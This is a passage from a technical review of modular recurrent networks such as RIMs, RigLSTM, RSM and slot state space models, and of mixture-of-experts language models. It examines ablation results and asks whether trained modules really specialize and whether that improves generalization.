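RIMs differ from an LSTM in several ways at once: separate modules, competition for the input, sparse activation and communication by attention. Goyal and colleagues removed some of these in turn. On the copying task, the results included:

| Network | Error, gap of 50 | Error, gap of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.00 | 3.56 |
| One module, no input attention | 0.0 | 0.2 |
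| Six modules, no input attention, all active | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Six modules, three active, no communication | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Nine modules, all active | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Nine modules, three to five active | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Without communication, the network could not learn the task at the original length. More surprisingly, a single module's error was far below the LSTM's, although it had no other modules to compete with or divide the task among. Goyal and colleagues note that a single module differs from an ordinary LSTM because it can still attend to itself. With only one item to read, the softmax weight is always 1, so stage 4 reduces to new h = h̃ + Uh̃. Most of the improvement on this task may therefore come from one added linear step. Sparse activation accounts for the remaining drop in error, from about 0.2 to zero.

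The copying results also depend on the exact settings. With five of six modules active, the error was 3.5 in one version of the results, as bad as the LSTM's, but with eight of nine active it was only 0.10. The same 300-unit LSTM has an error of 2.28 in one version of the table and 4.32 in another. The team found that activating between 30 and 70 per cent of the modules worked best.

Accuracy on the digits varied widely with the number of active modules. At 19×19 pixels, it was 73.4 per cent with four of six modules active, 43.1 per cent with five and 56.2 per cent with all six, compared with 52.2 per cent for the LSTM. Generalization therefore did not improve steadily in these results as activation became sparser, since five active modules did worse than six. Each figure averages three runs and has no error range, so chance may explain this reversal, but in that case it could also explain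 some of the gap between four and five.

In Atari, by contrast, four and five active modules gave similar scores in most games. The main text and the appendix differ on which was slightly better. Removing the input attention lowered Atari scores substantially, but they remained above the LSTM's.

The half-cheetah results are the best evidence for sparse activation:

| Network | Reward, training conditions | Reward, disturbed joints |
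|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 ± 100 | 2,500 ± 300 |
| RIMs, all six modules active | 5,500 ± 100 | 2,700 ± 400 |
| RIMs, no input attention | 5,400 ± 100 | 3,200 ± 50 |
| RIMs, three of six active | 5,300 ± 200 | 3,800 ± 200 |

All four networks learned the original task about equally well. Under disturbance, dividing the network into modules made almost no difference when all the modules stayed active, while activating only half of them made a large difference. But sparse activation might help for a reason other than specialization, perhaps because unexpected input changes only part of the memory at each step.

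Goyal and colleagues mention another possible reason for good performance on long sequences. Dividing a network into modules makes its recurrent matrices smaller, whether or not the modules specialize, and researchers analyzing a related network had found that smaller recurrent matrices make training more stable over many steps.

A carefully tuned LSTM might also have closed some of these gaps. The team did not tune the RIMs systematically either, and writes that its goal was "not to outperform highly optimized baselines". It used the architecture to test a broader hypothesis, and says better designs could probably do the same. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about benchmark scores, but the team also credits specialization with "remarkably improved generalization" in the conference abstract, and the comparisons with an LSTM do not isolate the effect of specialization.

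### What the modules responded to

To test whether modules followed particular balls, Goyal and colleagues divided the picture into six horizontal strips and gave each module input from only one strip. Four modules could be active at a time, and there were four balls. Early in training, the active modules were mostly those whose strips contained balls. This correlation weakened as predictions improved. The team suggests that a ball's motion is predictable enough that the network no longer needs constant input about it.

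That is plausible, since a module that has learned how a ball moves could follow it for a while without new input. But only active modules update their state in stage 3, so an inactive module can't move its estimate of the ball forward, and another module would have to do that. The strips also tie each module to a place, so a ball that crosses into another strip passes to a different module. Even the early pattern therefore shows only that modules respond to a ball in their strip, not that each module has learned the motion of one ball.

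The team also tested whether the modules were independent by switching one off. They trained networks on videos of two moving handwritten digits, showed them five real frames, and had them predict the next 25 with one module masked. If the modules were independent, the others should work much as they did before. The team reports that this happened only with sparse activation, and that without it the modules came to depend on one another. Similar masking left LSTMs, Transformers and other networks unable to predict anything meaningful.

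The evidence consists of example images, with no measure of how much each prediction changed. It also suggests that good performance and independent modules can require different settings. One of the networks whose modules depended on one another had three of five active. This share, 60 per cent, is within the range that worked best for copying. The best network on the digit-recognition task had a larger share active, four of six.

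## Whether trained modules specialize, and whether this improves generalization

The experiments on RIMs could not show whether specialization improved performance, partly because nobody knew exactly which mechanisms had produced the data. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) instead generated data from known rules. They also built one network whose modules matched the rules from the start, to measure how much a perfect match improves performance.

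### A test with known rules

In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for one of R rules, which play the part of mechanisms. The correct answer is y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, where each rule has its own α and β. If rule 1 has α = 2 and β = 1, and rule 2 has α = −1 and β = 3, the input (1, 2) gives 4 under rule 1 and 5 under rule 2. Other versions use rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks, where the rule can change at every step of a sequence.

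Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of network, all of which receive both the numbers and the label:

- The monolithic network is a single large network.
- The modular network has one module per rule. Each module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the network averages the answers, weighted by confidence.
- The label-routed network is the same, except that the weights depend only on the label. It still has to learn which module should take which rule.
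- The correctly routed network always sends rule 1 to module 1, rule 2 to module 2 and so on.

They trained about 20,000 networks of various sizes on 2 to 32 rules. To measure collapse, they used the share of the work p(m) that each module m receives when all rules are equally common:

C_W = 1 − R minₘ p(m)

Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 is never used. Their shares of the work are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5 for modules 1 to 4, so C_W = 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible value. If module 3 had handled a tenth of the work, C_W would be 0.6.

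Low collapse does not imply specialization, because modules that fire at random also share the work equally. A second measure therefore tests how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

S = 1 − I(m; r)/log R

Here I(m; r) is the ordinary statistical mutual information between module and rule. S is 0 when the module identifies the rule exactly and 1 when it reveals nothing. For four modules and four rules, the two measures give:

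| How the modules divide the rules | Collapse C_W | Lack of specialization S |
|---|---|---|
| One rule each | 0 | 0 |
| All fire at random | 0 | 1 |
| Two take one rule each, one takes two, one takes none | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module takes everything | 1 | 1 |

The correctly routed network performed best in most comparisons, on both familiar and shifted data, and it learned faster. Its advantage was largest with many rules. The ordinary modular network generally outperformed the monolithic one, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well or sometimes better. Collapse and lack of specialization both worsened as the number of rules increased. Routing by label reduced collapse somewhat but improved specialization only slightly.

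These results support premise 3, that modules help when they match the mechanisms, and count against premise 4, that training produces this match. Mittal and colleagues prove that the modular network can represent everything the correctly routed one can, so training failed to find a solution that the architecture allowed. Bengio and his co-authors concluded that modular networks need "additional inductive biases", such as a training term that rewards using the modules evenly.

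However, the experiment differed somewhat from the test of premise 4 that the earlier papers call for. The modules formed simple weighted mixtures, so every module with some weight on an example also learned from it. The 2018 experts and RIMs both use stricter competition, and RIMs also exchange information. Every training step used new data, whereas modularity should help most when examples are scarce. The shifts were also mild, consisting of larger input numbers or longer sequences. The rules never changed, so the experiment did not test whether changing one rule would require repairing only one module.

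### How RIMs fared in other studies

Goyal and colleagues had not released code for the bouncing-balls task, so Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *RigLSTM*, wrote their own version of RIMs for it. They compared it with an LSTM and with RigLSTM, their own modular design. The networks saw 15 frames and predicted the next ten, which avoids the unreliable later frames of the original test. The figures are prediction errors for the best of five runs:

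| Balls in training | Balls in test | LSTM | RIMs | RigLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 39.2 | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| 4 | 6–8 | 72.8 | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| 6–8 | 6–8 | 28.8 | 32.6 | 31.5 |
| 6–8 | 4 | 54.5 | 44.3 | 42.6 |

The RIMs again beat the LSTM in both shifted tests. The comparison between networks trained on six to eight balls is more informative, because the LSTM did better than the RIMs on that number of balls but worse on four. The LSTM's poor result on four balls therefore can't be explained by it having learned the original task badly.

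Wang and colleagues argue that RIMs make specialization difficult because every active module receives the same input, merely scaled by a different amount. RigLSTM first transforms the input into six different versions, and each module selects the ones most relevant to its state. On digits enlarged from 14×14 to 24×24 pixels, RigLSTM classified 59.6 per cent correctly, compared with 38.1 per cent for RIMs. Removing parts of the design gave these results:

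| Version of RigLSTM | Accuracy at 16×16 | Accuracy at 24×24 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.5% | 59.6% |
| All modules active | 91.1% | 54.0% |
| Active modules chosen at random | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Input not transformed | 86.3% | 35.8% |

Choosing the relevant modules helped RigLSTM, but even with modules chosen at random, it did much better than RIMs at 24×24. More than half of its lead therefore does not depend on which modules are active. Sparse activation slightly reduced accuracy on the mild shift and raised it on the large one, similar to the earlier half-cheetah results for RIMs.

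This may explain why Lin (2022), in *Modular Neural Networks for Video Prediction*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, judged sparse activation more harshly. Lin tested networks on the same kinds of video they had trained on. With all six modules active, RIMs had a higher error than a GRU on moving digits (96.3 against 89.5) and a lower error on moving coloured shapes (74.8 against 85.6). (The thesis's conclusion swaps the two datasets, but its tables agree with each other.) Activating only four of the six modules raised the error on digits to 131.7. These tests don't measure performance on shifted data, where sparse activation might still have helped.

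Lin's other observations give more reason to doubt that the modules specialize. In the two example digit videos that Lin plotted, the same modules stayed active after the first two steps, so the network was not switching between modules as the scene changed. When Lin trained a network with four active modules and then activated all six, the error rose to 191.3. Lin suggests that some modules had received too little training and disrupted the others, which would be a form of collapse.

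Lin also tested independence on the coloured shapes, which pass over one another without colliding, so a module that follows one shape should need no information from the others. When Lin cut off communication between the modules in a trained network, its predictions became unrecognizable. With communication restored but two of six modules switched off, one object disappeared and a red square turned blue, even though the videos contain at most three objects and four modules were still active. Lin's networks normally kept all their modules active, so these results are consistent with Goyal and colleagues' earlier report that modules come to depend on each other when all are active. Together, the findings suggest a trade-off for video prediction, because sparse activation made Lin's predictions worse and full activation probably made the modules dependent.

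In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021), Madan, Ke and colleagues, including Schölkopf and Bengio, tried to improve the training instead. Their method alternates between two phases. In the fast phase, the active modules learn from short stretches of experience while the attention parameters stay fixed. In the slow phase, the attention parameters learn from stretches four times as long while the modules stay fixed. The idea is that individual pieces of knowledge may need to change quickly, but the way they fit together is more stable.

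The team trained agents in a small simulated room, where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, then tested them in larger rooms without further training. In the largest room, agents using the new method succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for an LSTM and 2 per cent for ordinary RIMs. So ordinary RIMs do not keep their advantage over an LSTM under every kind of change between training and testing.

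It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from modularity. In a separate experiment, an LSTM also did better when it learned at two speeds, but the test in larger rooms did not include that version of the LSTM. However, Madan and colleagues found that the modular network did less well when the attention learned quickly and the modules slowly, which supports their choice to do the reverse.

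They also switched off active modules to show that each has a specific role. Agents took 192 steps with three active modules, 243 with two and 2,179 with one. But almost any network gets worse when it loses parts, so evidence of specific roles would have to show that removing different modules damages different abilities.

### Separating objects from mechanisms

One possible reason for these difficulties is that RIMs give each module both a memory and a rule for updating it. If two balls obey the same physics and a different module follows each one, both modules must learn the same laws of motion separately. If a third ball appears, a module that hasn't learned those laws may have to follow it. *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio also co-authored, describes this as conflating objects with mechanisms.

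Their design, RSM, separates the two. An encoder, trained beforehand, turns each video frame into a set of slots, which are lists of numbers that each describe one object. A separate set of five or seven modules contains the rules of change, and any module can act on any slot. To predict the next frame, the network takes the slots one at a time and does the following:

1. It uses attention to summarize all the slots, including their recent history and any updates already made for the next frame.
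2. It chooses one module, based on this summary and the current slot.
3. The chosen module calculates how the slot should change.
4. The network adds that change to the slot and moves on to the next one.

Two falling balls can therefore use the same module, and a ball that hits a wall can switch to another. In an example that Nguyen and colleagues examined, one module handled collisions, one sideways movement, one falling and one objects at rest, while a fifth had no obvious role. This is closer to the original idea of matching modules to mechanisms than one module per ball would be. But the evidence comes from visually inspecting examples, not from a measure like those Mittal and colleagues used.

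The main test of generalization used PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the player places a red ball so that a green object touches a blue or purple one. Each puzzle belongs to a template, and the team tested the networks on new puzzles from familiar templates and on puzzles from new templates. The score depends on both how many puzzles a network solves and how few attempts it needs.

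| Network | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| RSM | 82.9 | 57.4 |
| SwitchFormer | 78.3 | 48.4 |
| NPS | 80.5 | 42.6 |
| SlotFormer | 76.4 | 42.5 |

SlotFormer is a Transformer that also works on slots but has no separate modules for different kinds of motion. All four networks therefore start with the scene divided into objects, so RSM's lead must come from how it predicts their movement. Reusable modules alone do not explain the lead, because NPS has them too and scored no better than SlotFormer on new templates. Each update in NPS uses information from only one other object, whereas RSM's summary covers them all. Nguyen and colleagues did not include RIMs in the comparison, so it does not directly measure how much the redesign improved on them.

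*Slot State Space Models* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to state space models, a newer kind of sequence model. A state space model updates its memory mainly by multiplying it by a matrix and adding the input, so it trains much faster on long sequences than an LSTM. Jiang and colleagues divided the memory into slots and gave each slot its own block of the matrix, so that slots cannot directly affect each other during an update. Between updates, the slots exchange information through attention.

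Jiang and colleagues' model predicted frames of bouncing balls better than a version with undivided memory. RIMs also beat the networks with undivided memory but did worse than the newer slot-based ones. In another test, networks had to remember the colours of blinking balls over sequences of 80 to 2,560 steps, and RIMs failed at every length. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RIMs were hard to train because each module had its own parameters. They built a similar recurrent network in which all the slots share parameters and update at every step, and it trained more stably and performed better than RIMs.

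That result changes what we can conclude from these models' success. The slots have separate memories but share one learned update rule, so they are not modules in the sense of having their own parameters. The newer model keeps objects separate but drops both separate parameters and sparse activation. Its results support dividing up the memory, but they are not evidence that modules learn different mechanisms.

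### Whether larger networks need built-in modules

Many large language models already contain modules, usually called experts, because activating only some of them reduces computation. Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, review this work and find little sign that the experts specialize by subject. Mixtral, for example, outperformed models of similar size without experts on reading and reasoning tasks, but its developers found that it did not assign experts by domain. Gendron and colleagues also cite Clark and others' comparison of routing methods, in which the gain from specialized modules was large for small language models and shrank as the models grew.

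Gendron and colleagues tried to force specialization. They combined several copies of a pretrained language model, each with over a billion parameters. A router groups texts by similarity and sends each group to its own specialist module, while a general module processes every text. A training penalty reduces the mutual information between the internal outputs of the general module and those of the specialists, to discourage them from learning the same things.

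The design improved performance on some abstract and causal reasoning tasks with shifted data, but the modules still relied partly on general knowledge from pretraining, which further training did not remove. The penalty encourages the modules' outputs to be statistically independent, which is different from independence between mechanisms, so a low penalty is weak evidence that the modules have found mechanisms.

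A more basic challenge is that a monolithic network might learn to combine mechanisms without built-in modules. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tests this with artificial tasks. Each task is a small network formed by adding together several weight matrices from a shared set, in varying strengths. An ordinary neural network receives an input and a description of the task and must reproduce the small network's output. Choosing three matrices from 16 gives 560 combinations, even before varying the strengths, so one can train on some combinations and test on others.

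Given enough training tasks and a large enough network, the ordinary networks handled new combinations almost perfectly. With 16 blocks and up to three per task, the networks' outputs explained between 95 and 100 per cent of the variance in the correct outputs, depending on how the researchers described the task. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons required grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but they do not prove that training will find a suitable network.

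In the successful networks, a linear function of the internal activity could identify which blocks a task contained, and the more accurately it did so, the better the network handled new combinations. These networks were not recurrent, but their success suggests that a network can combine mechanisms correctly without the strict separation that Goyal and colleagues had argued an ordinary recurrent network would need.

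However, the training data had to include every block, and no group of blocks could appear only with each other. Performance also fell when some blocks were rare. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar dependence on variety in image recognition. In basic settings, accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 per cent on unseen combinations of familiar visual features, and adding more training images was not enough to fix this. Increasing the number of classes helped, even when the total number of images stayed the same.

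The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest, because both find that networks need to train on varied combinations and that more examples of the same combinations are a poor substitute. This gives some support to Schölkopf and colleagues' objection that nobody can check in advance whether training data are varied enough. Redhardt and colleagues could control the variety only because they made the tasks themselves, and they acknowledge that the process that generates real data is mostly unknown.

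They also found that Transformers generalized from fewer training tasks than simpler networks did, so architecture still affects how much data a network needs. Their results show that this kind of generalization doesn't require built-in modules when data are plentiful and varied. But they studied only standard architectures, so their results don't show whether modules could reduce the amount of data needed.
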